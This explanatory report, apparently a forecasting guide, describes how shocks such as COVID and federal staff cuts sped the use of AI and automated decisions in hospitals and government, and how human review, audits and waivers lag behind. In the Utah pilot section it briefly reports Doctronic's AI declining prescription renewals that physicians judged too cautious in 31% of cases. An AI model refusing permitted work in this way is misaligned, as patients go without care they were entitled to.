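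A larger test followed in 2023, three years after hospitals began using the index for COVID. *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults* (Byrd, Southwell and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 5 million predictions for 13,737 patients. The index's ability to distinguish patients who deteriorated from those who did not was acceptable when the researchers judged each prediction separately, but poor when they judged each hospital stay as a whole. The second measure is closer to what a ward needs, because a long stay can add hundreds of easy predictions to the first measure.

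### How many hospitals did the same

Between January and April 2021, Reuter contacted 80 hospitals about their decision tools. Of the 26 that replied, 12 (46%) had used machine learning or automated decision systems in their pandemic response. The share of all 80 could be anywhere from 15% to 83%, depending on how many of the other 54 had used such systems. Larger hospitals and academic centres used the tools more often, so the survey cannot give a national figure.

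While tests were scarce, Cleveland Clinic predicted which patients were likely to test positive. Later it predicted which ones might need hospital care, so that nurses knew whom to call first. Stanford started with Epic's index and then built its own model. Testing it on 159 past patients and checking it with a hospital group in Salt Lake City took several months. By the time it was ready to use, cases were falling, and Stanford shelved it.

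Some well-equipped hospitals, including Duke Health and UC San Francisco Health, declined to use such models at all. Erich Huang, Duke's chief data officer for quality, doubted that a model suited to last month's conditions would still suit next month's.

### How a shock changes the data

Huang's worry is known as dataset shift. A model learns patterns from past patients, and it can perform worse when the patients change. Alerts from Epic's sepsis tool, which missed two thirds of cases in an earlier test, show how quickly a shock can change the patients on a ward. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the tool's alerts three weeks before and three weeks after each hospital system's first COVID case.

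| | Three weeks before | Three weeks after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 | −35% |
| Alerts a day | 953 | 1,363 | +43% |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% | more than doubled |

Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so many of the healthier patients were missing. If their absence had been the only change, and none of them would have set off alerts, the share would have risen to 14% (953 ÷ 6,634) and the number of alerts would have stayed the same. The 410 extra alerts a day must have come from sicker patients, the tool mistaking COVID for sepsis, or both. Wong and colleagues did not test the tool's accuracy, so they could not tell how much each contributed. Michigan's nurses found the number of alerts unmanageable, and the hospital switched them off in April 2020.

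A shock can also change how often a model's alerts are correct, even if the model is no worse at telling which patients will deteriorate. At Michigan, 4.0% of general ward stays in 2019 involved a serious deterioration, compared with 24.3% of COVID stays. Suppose a threshold catches 39% of patients who will deteriorate and wrongly flags 5% of the others, roughly as the index did at 68.8. About three in four alerts would be correct if 26% of patients deteriorate, but only about one in four if 4% do. Staff who learned to trust the alerts during a surge would therefore trust them too much once ordinary patients returned.

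Dataset shift does not always make a model worse. Cummings measured the index's discrimination at 0.80 for COVID patients and 0.76 for general ward patients from the year before. The developers of a rival model made this comparison, and their model did better in both groups, but they had no obvious reason to favour the index in one group over the other. Hospitals can't know whether a shift has made a model better or worse without checking.

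### Models built during the emergency

New models did worse than existing ones that hospitals repurposed. *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19* (Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues, 2020) reviewed models as they appeared, with several updates. An early version covered 145 models. According to *Predicting COVID-19 mortality with electronic medical records*, the reviewers judged all 50 that predicted severity "poorly reported, highly biased, and overly optimistic". One scoring system with a discrimination of 0.90 was based on 27 patients.

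The final version assessed 606 prognostic models and validations. Two thirds had too few patients, and it rated 29 at low risk of bias. Among those at low risk, discrimination ranged from 0.77 to 0.93 in development studies but from 0.56 to 0.78 in tests on new patients. The published accuracy of a hastily built model is therefore a poor guide to its performance on another hospital's patients.

Models that read chest X-rays and CT scans had a worse record. Roberts and colleagues reviewed 62 studies in 2021 and found that none of the models were fit for clinical use. According to *The Applications of Artificial Intelligence in Chest Imaging of COVID-19 Patients*, the recurring faults were small or mixed datasets and insufficient validation.

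Many developers took their COVID images from one collection and their healthy images from another. A model could then score well by recognising the collection, for example from differences in how hospitals processed the images, without learning anything about the disease. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee demonstrated this in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. They also warned that testing at a second hospital may miss the problem, because the same misleading clue can be present there.

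### Emergency permission from the FDA

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, offered two faster routes in 2020. Under one, the emergency use authorisation, it could allow an unapproved product that "may be effective" if the likely benefits outweighed the risks and there was no adequate approved alternative. CLEW Medical's software for predicting deterioration in intensive care patients received an emergency authorisation in 2020 and ordinary clearance in early 2021.

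The other route was a set of enforcement policies, in which the FDA announced that it would not object during the emergency if makers of certain products skipped the usual review. The policies covered some changes to remote monitoring devices and some software for treating psychiatric disorders. The public health emergency ended in May 2023, and many of these policies lapsed that November after a 180-day transition. The FDA replaced the temporary policy for remote monitors with a lasting one. Emergency use authorisations can outlast the public health emergency, because they stay in force until the FDA revokes them or the government ends the separate declaration behind them.

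Most of the tools in Reuter's survey had gone through no regulatory review. The FDA did not require it for most software that recommends a diagnosis or treatment to a clinician. A count of emergency authorisations would therefore have missed most of the jump, including the hospitals' own models.

### When waiting for evidence costs more

Stanford's careful testing meant that its model helped nobody during the winter surge. In a surge, the alternative to an untested tool may be no care at all. Cleveland Clinic's nurses could not call thousands of patients a day, so someone or something had to decide which patients to call first.

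The Michigan results suggest how useful a mediocre tool can be in that position. If nurses can check only 14 of every 100 patients and know nothing else about them, choosing at random would reach about 14% of those who are going to deteriorate. The index also flagged 14% of patients, but that group included 39% of those who deteriorated, nearly three times as many. Nurses do know other things about their patients, though, and the study did not compare the index with their judgement.

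The argument for speed is strongest when a tool only orders a queue that staff will work through anyway, because a mistake then delays care and staff may still catch it. The argument is much weaker when the tool decides who receives no further attention, as it would have done at the field hospital.

### Decision-support rules in 2026

US hospitals could now deploy some kinds of AI with even less review than in 2020. In 2016, Congress exempted decision-support software from device regulation if it meets four conditions. One is that the software does not analyse medical images (Cooley, *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, 2026). Another is that clinicians can review the basis for a recommendation themselves and need not rely mainly on the software (Covington, *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance*, 2026).

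In January, the agency revised its interpretation of these conditions in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The change allows more products onto the market without prior review, according to McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026). The FDA did not ask for public comments first. In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026), Gonzalez and Newberger call this unusual for changes of this size.

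The condition about independent review assumes that clinicians have time for it. A doctor with 12 patients can check why the software recommends a drug, but the same doctor with 30 patients may accept the recommendation without checking it. The software would still qualify for the exemption, because the condition concerns its intended use. During a staff shortage, the software's recommendations can therefore become the final decisions without anyone needing a waiver.

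### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah has gone further and lets AI issue some prescriptions itself. A state office can suspend specific state rules for a company for 12 months, with up to two extensions, while it collects evidence. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, the office's director, Zach Boyd, cited too few health workers, long waits and high prices. Emergencies can bring similar problems, although this shortage is a slow one.

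*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026, Becker's Hospital Review) describes the newest pilot, which began on 5 October 2026. For $4.99 a month, adults can send photographs of their face to Nolla Health's system, which chooses from a short list of creams and gels for mild or moderate acne. Two other companies, Doctronic and Legion Health, have AI that renews prescriptions a clinician has already written. None of the pilots covers controlled drugs.

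| Company | AI's task | First stage: a physician approves each prescription | Later stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nolla Health | First prescriptions for acne | For the first 100 patients | Review after issue for about the next 500 patients, then weekly samples |
| Legion Health | Renewals of psychiatric drugs | For the first 250 requests, with over 98% agreement | Review after issue for the next 1,000, with over 99% agreement, then monthly samples |
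| Doctronic | Renewals of nearly 200 common drugs | For the first 250 prescriptions in each drug group | Review soon after issue, then random samples |

Accounts of Nolla's stages differ. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), one physician approves each early prescription, and later reviews are daily, then weekly. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a stricter start, with two physicians and at least 95% agreement required before the second stage. Its later reviews are less frequent, with weekly, then monthly samples of at least 10%. A forecasting question about the pilot should resolve according to the signed agreement, which the state publishes.

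A hundred patients are enough to reveal common errors but may not reveal rare ones. If the system makes a serious mistake in one case in 100, there is a 37% chance that none will appear among the first 100 patients. With Legion's 250 cases, the chance is 8%.

Doctronic's early results show why the first stage can take so long. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals Doctronic's system recommended in the first five months. That rate would not be enough for Legion to advance, although a second physician often sided with the AI, and at least one of the two approved the renewal in 97% of cases. When the AI declined to renew, the reviewing physicians considered it too cautious in 31% of cases. The sample was small, and the reviewers worked for the company.

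In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical board asked the state to stop Doctronic's pilot. The state refused because physicians were still approving every renewal, according to the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). It has since tightened the rule for advancing, which now requires 250 prescriptions in each drug group instead of 250 in total. An earlier status report from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy recorded no serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefits.

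Seven months after the partnership began, Doctronic was still in its first stage. At that pace, a pilot launched on the first day of a three-month emergency would save physicians little time before the emergency ended. The jump would be larger if the state skipped stages, or if a company had already completed them and only needed permission to cover more drugs.

Federal law is another limit, because a state cannot waive it. Law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that it was an open question whether Nolla's system was a medical device and needed FDA permission. Utah's main safeguard requires the company to return to full human review immediately after a severe adverse event. Doing so depends on having physicians in reserve and might be impossible during the kind of shortage that made AI attractive.

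### Mammography, where testing came first

In breast screening, hospitals can already draw on a randomised trial of about 106,000 Swedish women. Normally, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, software estimated the risk of cancer and marked suspicious areas. Most mammograms then went to one radiologist, and those with the highest risk went to two.

Gommers and colleagues published the full results in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, without producing more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common, but the difference was not statistically significant. Interim results had shown that AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%, according to a January report by the medical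 news site ecancer.

The trial began enrolling women in 2021, so the full evidence took nearly five years, much longer than a hospital could wait in an emergency. The results also cover only one procedure, in which a person still reads every image, so they don't show that the software could work alone. They are much less useful to hospitals where one radiologist already reads each mammogram, as is usual in the United States.

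### A hospital that loses 30% of its radiologists

Suppose a European hospital needs 2,000 hours of radiologists' time a month and has exactly that much. An epidemic then removes 30% of its radiologists for three months, leaving it 600 hours short each month. The hours in the table are invented, but the saving on mammograms comes from the Swedish trial.

| Task | Hours a month | Tested tool? | Hours saved |
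|---|---|---|---|
| Screening mammograms, two readers | 500 | Yes, for this procedure | 220 |
| Emergency scans | 700 | No | 0 |
| Scheduled scans | 600 | No | 0 |
| Biopsies and other procedures | 200 | No | 0 |

The tested tool covers 11% of the department's normal workload, leaving 380 hours a month (19%) uncovered. If the hospital still needs two months to connect the tool to its systems, the tool saves 220 hours over the whole emergency instead of 660.

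The hospital could postpone scheduled scans to cover the shortfall. If each scan takes 20 minutes, it would have to postpone 1,140 a month, or 3,420 over three months. Once the radiologists return, the mammography tool still frees 220 hours a month, so clearing the backlog takes just over five months. That gives the manager a good reason to keep the tool after the emergency.

Alternatively, the hospital could let untested AI read those scans alone. If the AI missed a serious finding that a radiologist would have caught in one of every 100 scans, 34 patients would be affected. The untested AI would still be the better choice if postponing the scans harmed more people than that, but the manager doesn't know how many patients either option would harm. A safer compromise is to let the AI suggest which postponed scans a radiologist should read first.

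The tested tool could therefore take over about 11% of this hospital's work, and a person would still read each image. Untested AI could take over another 0% to 19%, depending on how much risk the hospital accepts, and would account for nearly all of the oversight gap.

If the hospital lost 30% of its nurses, it would have a different problem, because alert systems create work for nurses. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* describes a model that produced six false alerts for every true one. Such alerts may still be worth having. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pools 18 studies and reports that patients in emergency departments with alert systems had a 19% lower risk of death. But if alerts rose by 43%, as they did in 2020, while 30% of the nurses were away, each remaining nurse would have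 about twice as many to answer (1.43 ÷ 0.7 = 2.04). The hospital might then have to switch the tool off, which would reduce its use of AI during the shock.

### Signs that a deployment is going wrong

Alert volume is the easiest warning sign to track because the software counts alerts itself. In the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, Singh argues that hospitals need a plan for sudden increases, since even well-resourced ones can respond to only a limited number of alerts. The number of alerts per staff member on duty would give an earlier warning than the total, which can stay flat while the workforce shrinks.

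Drift, a gradual change in the patients or in the model's accuracy, is harder to see. A hospital can check for it by comparing the share of patients flagged each week with the share who deteriorate. If flags double but deteriorations don't, the model has probably become less reliable. If both double, the model may be working well in a sicker population. The comparison has to include patients who were never flagged, or it will miss cases like the 63 in Michigan.

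The most misleading sign is a fall in overrides, where clinicians reject the AI's recommendation, because a manager might take it as proof that the system has improved. Doctronic's physicians initially disagreed with 9% of its recommended renewals. At that rate, the chance of 50 approvals in a row is below 1%, so such a run suggests that the system has changed or that the reviewers have stopped reading. The hospital can find out which by adding a few cases with known errors to the queue and counting how many the reviewers catch.

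## Estimating the jump in government

### England's cancelled exams

On 18 March 2020, England's education secretary cancelled that summer's school exams. Universities offer places based on A levels, the exams students take at about 18, so the government still needed grades. The exams regulator, Ofqual, produced them with a statistical model far simpler than today's AI. The case is still useful for forecasting because within five months an algorithm went from having no part in grading to shaping the results of a whole year group.

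Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) describes the method, which worked roughly as follows.

1. Teachers estimated the grade each student would most likely have achieved, and ranked the students in each subject.
2. The model predicted how many of each grade the school would have earned. It used the school's past results in that subject and adjusted them if this year's students had done better or worse in earlier exams than their predecessors.
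3. Students received the predicted grades in rank order.

Suppose a class has 20 students, the model predicts two As, and the teachers suggest five. The students ranked third, fourth and fifth get a B, however good their work is. Ofqual gave the teachers' grades more weight where a school had fewer than 15 students in a subject, because no model can reliably predict results for such small groups.

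Ofqual had good reasons not to accept the teachers' grades, which would have raised the share of A* grades, the highest, from 7.7% to 13.9% in one year. Some schools were also more optimistic than others. Ofqual tested the model on 2019 data, and in 51 of 55 A-level subjects, the prediction was within one grade of the real result for more than 90% of students. But a student who deserved an A and got a B counts as a success by that standard, although a student can lose a university place over one grade. Similarly, 96.4% of final grades were within one grade of the teacher's, even though the model lowered almost 40% of the teachers' grades, as The London Economic (2020) reported.

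Students received their A-level results on 13 August, and ministers defended the system as "robust". Two days later, Ofqual published criteria for using mock exam grades in appeals and then retracted them, according to evidence to the UK Parliament's Education Committee. On 17 August, the government abandoned the model and gave each student the teacher's grade, unless the model's was higher. The education secretary, Gavin Williamson, said the model had produced more inconsistencies than an appeals process could resolve (Research Professional News' *U-turn over exams fiasco sees A level students get teacher-assessed grades*). Ofqual's chair apologised and acknowledged that appeals had burdened teachers preparing for the new term (Taylor (2020), in *Statement from Roger Taylor, Chair, Ofqual*).

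The decision also covered GCSEs, the exams that students take at about 16, whose results were due later that week (*GCSE and A level students to receive centre assessment grades*). The government therefore corrected those grades before students received them.

The correction was slower than the four days suggest. The *Guardian* had reported on 7 August that the model would lower nearly 40% of A-level grades, and *The exams catastrophe* (2020), from the higher-education think tank HEPI, points to a warning about seven weeks before that. A parliamentary committee had made recommendations in July. Ministers changed course only after students received their results.

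### California's fraud flags

California's Employment Development Department (EDD) pays the state's unemployment benefits. In January 2021, claims from newly unemployed workers were still about five times the normal level, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office (2021), which advises the state legislature. Criminals were also using stolen identities to claim benefits. The state estimated suspected fraud during the pandemic at about $20 billion, 94% of it in temporary federal programmes that lacked basic safeguards.

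The Legislative Analyst's Office's *Improving California's Unemployment Insurance Program* (2022) reports that EDD hired a consultant in December 2020 to check nearly 10 million claims for signs of fraud. EDD told the California State Auditor that the consultant, Thomson Reuters, compared its data with standard fraud measures. The consultant flagged 1.1 million claims, and EDD stopped paying them without warning the claimants, who then had to prove their identity through a new online service. More than half of the flagged claims, 600,000, were legitimate, and those workers went several weeks without benefits.

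Early press reports give a higher total because EDD suspended 1.4 million claims and sent 1.1 million of the claimants to the identity check (Pacific Coast Business Times' *State says it's still getting a handle on unemployment fraud*).

The consultant's check wrongly flagged only about 6% of legitimate claims (600,000 ÷ 9.5 million), assuming the other 500,000 flags were all correct and few fraudulent claims escaped. But there were so many legitimate claims that the wrong flags outnumbered the correct ones. An agency told that a fraud tool clears 94% of honest claimants might not expect most of its flags to be wrong.

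The number of wrong flags may also be higher than 600,000. By 18 February 2021, seven weeks after the freeze, about 454,000 people had never opened the email telling them to verify their identity, and EDD had classed only 67,000 claims as known or suspected fraud. Not responding is poor evidence of fraud because, as the Legislative Analyst's Office notes, many people had already used up their benefits and had little reason to answer EDD.

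The Legislative Analyst's Office argues that EDD could have told claimants before the freeze and given them 30 days to prove their identity. At the average state benefit of about $330 a week, the freeze withheld roughly $200 million a week from people with legitimate claims. But if the other 500,000 flags were all correct, paying those claims for another 30 days at the same rate would have sent criminals about $700 million. Both figures are rough, because many of the claims fell under federal programmes that paid different amounts.

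EDD's ordinary procedures were not a safe alternative. During the pandemic, it disqualified 3.4 million claims because workers had not sent documents or because EDD had not processed them. Each field office held an estimated 450 pounds of unopened mail at the time. About 200,000 workers appealed, and 78% won. EDD reported only 705,000 denials to the legislature because it left out those made on procedural grounds.

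### Why one correction took days and the other took weeks

| | English A-level grades | California's fraud flags |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | Almost 40% of grades lowered | 1.1 million claims flagged, at least 600,000 of them wrongly |
| When people noticed | All on the same morning | When their payments stopped |
| Replacement available | Teachers' grades, on file since June | None without a new identity check |
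| How the correction worked | One decision for everyone | Each person had to prove the flag wrong |
| Time for the correction | Four days after results | Several weeks |

The English government could reverse course quickly because it already held another complete set of grades and could restore them with one decision. Doing so meant accepting higher grades that year, which Ofqual had tried to avoid. EDD had no list of genuine claims, so lifting the freeze for everyone would also have restarted payments to criminals.

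The students were also better able to complain than California's claimants. They could compare their results with their classmates', and headteachers and dozens of MPs from the governing party took up their case. The claimants were scattered, under suspicion, and short of money, and fewer than 1% of callers to EDD's call centres reached a member of staff. The Legislative Analyst's Office questioned the freeze about a month after it began, according to ABC10's *State analyst questions EDD decision to suspend 1.4 million accounts*, but by then many people had missed a month of payments.

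EDD was also poorly equipped to discover the problem on its own. The California State Auditor (2021) found that EDD did not measure how well any of its fraud tools worked.

To estimate how long a mistaken use of AI would last in government, a forecaster should therefore ask whether the agency keeps a usable alternative decision for each case and whether many people would discover the mistake at once. Many benefit programmes would meet neither condition.

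### Staff cuts in US federal agencies

Since 2025, the US government has been cutting staff and contracts at many agencies. The cuts are a shock in the sense used here because they remove the people who normally do or check the work. Unlike the pandemic, they were deliberate, and the government does not plan to refill most of the posts, so any resulting use of AI is more likely to last.

At a conference in October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, who manages IT programmes and security at the Department of Agriculture, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable", saying "We just don't have the resources anymore" (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*).

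Rojas wanted AI agents to have "minimal privileges", and would let them run without a person only if the agency had a good risk-management framework, had analysed its networks and had a buffer zone between its internal systems and the outside world. The agency would also monitor the networks and tools continuously. Rojas called for national rules on AI as well, and partly disagreed with giving AI companies free rein. Rojas was talking about IT and security, so the remark isn't evidence of a plan to let AI decide farm loans or food benefits.

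Officials from other agencies described different approaches. Ajay Phogat of Customs and Border Protection wanted to keep humans in the loop, and said that someone who gives a gun to a child is still responsible for the consequences. The National Nuclear Security Administration restricts staff to specific models and monitors them continuously. Library of Congress staff propose more AI experiments than the library can support.

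The State Department estimates that its chatbot saves users about two hours a week. That is about 5% of a 40-hour week, so a department where everyone saved that much could lose about one employee in 20 and still do the same amount of work. To cut more staff, the department would need AI that finishes tasks by itself, or it would have to accept slower service.

### Disputes over veterans' claims

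The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) has used automation in benefit claims for years, and critics and officials disagree about what it does. Robert Orifici, the VA's deputy chief information officer, told a House subcommittee that a trained employee decides every disability claim and that AI only helps (U.S. Medicine's *AI helps VA decrease claims backlogs*). The main tool gathers and organises evidence. Paul Shute, who used to run the VA's benefits automation, told The War Horse that gathering, organising and understanding evidence took up about 86% of the time a claim was pending. He also said the tool does not make the final decision.

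Both statements can be true even when AI has a large influence on the result. An employee who relies on a summary may refuse a claim because the tool missed a hospital record. VA employees described a similar problem to Hogan in November 2026, saying that the tool makes mistakes that can delay or deny benefits (Hogan (2026), *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans' claims soar*). In July, Representative Nikki Budzinski had passed on reports from VA staff of incorrect information, when officials said that AI would not replace human claims processors (Robles (2026), *AI won't replace human claims processors, VA officials say*).

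*The VA's Race to Shrink Its Backlog Is Leading to 'Egregious' Mistakes* (Katz, 2026) reports that the number of veterans waiting for a second review of their claim has doubled since President Trump took office. One veteran received a refusal that mentioned medical problems unrelated to his case, and he suspected that someone had copied them from another veteran's letter. Katz links the errors to the rush to clear the backlog. The queue could also have doubled because the VA was deciding more claims or taking longer to review them, so the figure can't show how many errors AI caused.

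A different benefit provides better evidence. The VA pays monthly compensation to survivors of veterans whose deaths resulted from their service. Since May 2020, it has let software grant some of these claims without any human involvement. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans' Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) examined two samples of 80 such decisions, drawn from about 8,100 made between September 2023 and August 2024. The evidence supported most of the grants. At least 2% led to improper payments, worth at least $2.7 million, but without an equivalent rate for employees' decisions, these figures don't show whether the software did worse.

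Nearly all the decisions or letters had a legal or procedural fault, such as an incomplete list of the evidence. A VA analyst had reported that fault in April 2020, but the responsible office closed the report the same month without changing anything. The inspector general still found similar errors in decisions from autumn 2025. Survivors who had just been granted a benefit had little reason to complain about the letter. The office also checked automated decisions against a less demanding checklist than it used for employees' work.

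The VA agreed to revise that list but did not accept that the two lists should be identical. It agreed with only part of the main recommendation, to strengthen and monitor the automation, and said it was moving to a new platform. It also had "significant concerns" about how the inspector general chose the sample, which deliberately included extra cases involving high blood pressure. The inspector general replied that this had not affected the conclusions.

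The software can grant a claim but not refuse one, so its mistakes mostly cost the government money. An employee decides every claim the software cannot grant, including those from survivors with unusual cases. An agency under pressure could extend automation in this way with less risk to applicants than if it also let software refuse claims.

More automation is coming even without another shock. The administration's 2027 budget proposal includes $130 million for automation and AI in veterans' claims, according to Government Executive (2026). Growth of this kind belongs in the level expected without another shock.

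### Hiring and rulemaking

Officials have also argued over which uses of AI need strict safeguards. In August 2026, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets hiring policy for the government, advised agencies that AI for evaluating job applicants is generally not "high-impact". Agencies can then use it without the tests and impact assessments that high-impact uses require. OPM reasons that if an official independently checks the data and logic behind a recommendation before adopting it, that review justifies the decision (Alder, 2026, *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use*). OPM's chief information officer, Adam Starr, said that agencies had been "overly cautious".

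Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, welcomed the clear instructions but objected to this part. A summary or recommendation about a candidate can strongly affect who gets the job, even if an official signs the decision.

OPM's argument, like the FDA's exemption for decision-support software, assumes that the reviewer has enough time. If staff cuts lead officials to approve most recommendations without reading them, the AI becomes the main basis for the decision, even though nobody has changed its classification.

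As the administration tries to remove regulations quickly, critics worry that using AI in rulemaking could make agencies' decisions harder to explain and defend (Newhouse (2026), in *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*). US courts can strike down a rule if the agency cannot justify it, so each agency has a practical reason to keep people who understand the reasoning behind its rules. But a court case can take years, and the rule may affect people in the meantime.

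### What M-25-21 requires

The main federal rules on civilian AI are in memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the part of the White House that oversees the agencies, issued it. The memorandum defines AI as high-impact when its output is "a principal basis" for a decision with a significant effect on someone's rights, safety or access to services. AI is presumed to be high-impact if it is used to decide benefits, detect benefit fraud or screen job applicants, among many other purposes.

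Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put seven minimum practices in place for these uses. They must test the AI before deployment, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators, ensure suitable human oversight, offer people a timely human review and a chance to appeal where appropriate, and collect feedback. An agency that does not comply must stop using the AI.

There are several lawful ways around these practices.

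| Route | Who decides | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Waiver | The agency's chief AI officer | Written risk assessment, yearly recertification, report to OMB within 30 days, public summary |
| Finding that the use is not high-impact | An agency official, in writing to the chief AI officer | AI must not be a principal basis for the decision; public summary |
| Pilot | The chief AI officer | Limited scale and duration, a choice to opt out when possible |
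| Software that only follows fixed rules | Nobody, as it does not count as AI | None in the memorandum |

To grant a waiver, the chief AI officer must find that following the requirement would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". A benefits office missing a third of its staff could easily make the second argument. The officer cannot delegate the decision but does not need permission from outside the agency, because OMB only receives a report afterwards. A waiver can continue indefinitely if the officer recertifies it each year.

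Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* points out that the waiver process was already in the previous administration's memorandum, so it did not come from the current administration's enthusiasm for AI. There is a sound case for it, since an emergency service might do more harm by halting a useful tool than by using it before the paperwork is complete.

A forecaster who counts only waivers could miss most of the jump. An agency can avoid the same requirements by deciding that a use is not high-impact, as OPM encourages for hiring. The VA's software for survivors' claims applies fixed rules to data from scanned documents, so its decisions may fall outside the memorandum even though no person takes part in them. A model like England's for grading might also fall outside the memorandum's definition of AI.

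### Homeland Security's broader waiver

The Department of Homeland Security revised its AI directive in September 2026. According to *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026), the department's chief AI officer can now waive any requirement in the directive, including its bans on uses such as improper large-scale monitoring of individuals. That ban matters more now that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of the department, has awarded a $125 million contract, also in September, for services that could monitor a million people.

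Any waiver must be "consistent with law, regulation, and government-wide policy". Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, quotes this limit but still calls the provision "a loophole big enough to drive a truck through", because a capable officer could explain away conflicts with other policies. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology says "a rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule", and objects that waivers have no end date, need not be disclosed to lawmakers or the public, and are not independently reviewed by the department's privacy and civil rights staff. ICE says its use of AI is subject to governance and reporting requirements, and that it will check any AI in the contract against the directive.

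The limit has some force because M-25-21 is itself government-wide policy. If the chief AI officer waives one of the seven minimum practices, the duties to inform OMB and publish a summary should still apply. Those duties don't cover bans that exist only in the department's own directive, so Bowman's criticism is strongest for the bans and weaker for testing and appeals. The provision's effect will depend on whether the officer uses it, and forecasters would have difficulty detecting an unpublished waiver.

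Agencies can also introduce safeguards through a fast procedure. The General Services Administration, which handles much federal purchasing, issued contract terms for AI as a "deviation" from the usual regulations. Agencies could use the terms immediately and had to use them from 19 October 2026, while the formal rulemaking continued (Will (2026), in *'Hallelujah'*).

### War and national security systems

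A war could quickly increase the military's use of AI, but little of the increase would be visible under the civilian rules. M-25-21 does not apply to AI that is part of a national security system. The intelligence agencies are exempt from the seven minimum practices, and the Defense Department does not have to list its individual AI uses in the public inventory. Separate policies apply, including a Defense Department directive on autonomy in weapons.

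Resolving a question about military AI in wartime therefore requires a different source, such as a published approval or a budget document. The exam grades, fraud flags and staff cuts were all civilian cases, so they are weak evidence of how much a war would shorten military approvals. They are more relevant to civilian agencies that lose staff or face a surge of claims because of a war.

### Estimating the jump at one agency

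An estimate for a civilian agency can start from five facts.

1. Backlog. Find the number of new cases each month, and how quickly the agency has to clear the cases already waiting.
2. Staff lost. Estimate how many cases the remaining employees can decide. Reviewers and appeals staff need a separate count, because cuts may fall on them first.
3. Tools already authorised. Agencies publish their AI uses once a year. The VA's latest inventory lists 367 systems, as reported by Oliverio (2026), in *VA inventory report reveals 367 AI systems operating in healthcare*, but a system that writes meeting notes cannot decide pensions. Only tools connected to the relevant case records count.
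4. Permission. Find out who can sign a waiver, or whether the agency could classify the use as a pilot or as not high-impact. A chief AI officer can waive M-25-21's practices but cannot waive a law that requires a human decision.
5. Appeals. Check whether people learn that they have been refused, whether they can reach a person, and how long an appeal takes. The right to appeal should rest on a law, because a waiver can remove the one in M-25-21.

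The first three facts give the number of cases that AI could take over:

cases without staff = new cases + backlog to clear − cases the remaining staff can decide

cases AI decides = the smaller of the cases without staff and the cases that authorised tools may decide alone

A hypothetical federal benefits office receives 40,000 claims a month. Rule-based software, which the forecaster counts along with AI, grants the simplest 10%, and employees decide the other 36,000. A recession then raises claims to 60,000 a month, and budget cuts remove a quarter of the employees, so the rest can decide only 27,000. The office also wants to clear a backlog of 30,000 claims within six months, or 5,000 a month. That leaves 38,000 claims a month that employees can't decide (60,000 + 5,000 − 27,000).

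The software can still grant 10% of claims, which is now 6,000 a month. An AI tool drafts decisions on another 24,000 claims a month, and could decide them alone if the chief AI officer waived human oversight.

| | AI decides each month | Share of new claims | Jump | Backlog grows each month by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No waiver | 6,000 | 10% | 0 points | 27,000 |
| Waiver, but AI may only grant claims | 25,200 | 42% | 32 points | 7,800 |
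| Full waiver | 30,000 | 50% | 40 points | 3,000 |

The middle row assumes that the AI tool would refuse a fifth of its 24,000 claims, and that those 4,800 go to employees instead. The estimate of the jump assumes that software would have kept deciding 10% of claims without the shock.

The waiver matters far more than a small error in estimating staff losses. If the office lost 30% of its employees instead of 25%, the number of claims that AI could decide would not change, because the authorised tools are already at their limit. A forecaster should report the outcomes with and without a waiver separately, because an average would describe a situation that is unlikely to occur.

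Appeals have little effect on the size of the first jump, but they affect how long a mistake goes unnoticed. Suppose 5% of the AI tool's refusals are wrong and an appeal takes four months. Under the full waiver, the office would wrongly refuse 240 people a month, or 960 before the first appeal was decided. If AI may only grant claims, the office avoids those refusals, but its backlog grows by an extra 4,800 claims a month, and some people in that queue will also go without income.

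## Estimating how long oversight takes to catch up

After a jump in AI use, an institution can often hire more reviewers within months, but it may wait years for a legislature to change the law. A single figure for the oversight lag hides that difference, so a forecaster should estimate the lag separately for human review, independent testing, contracts and audits, and legislation.

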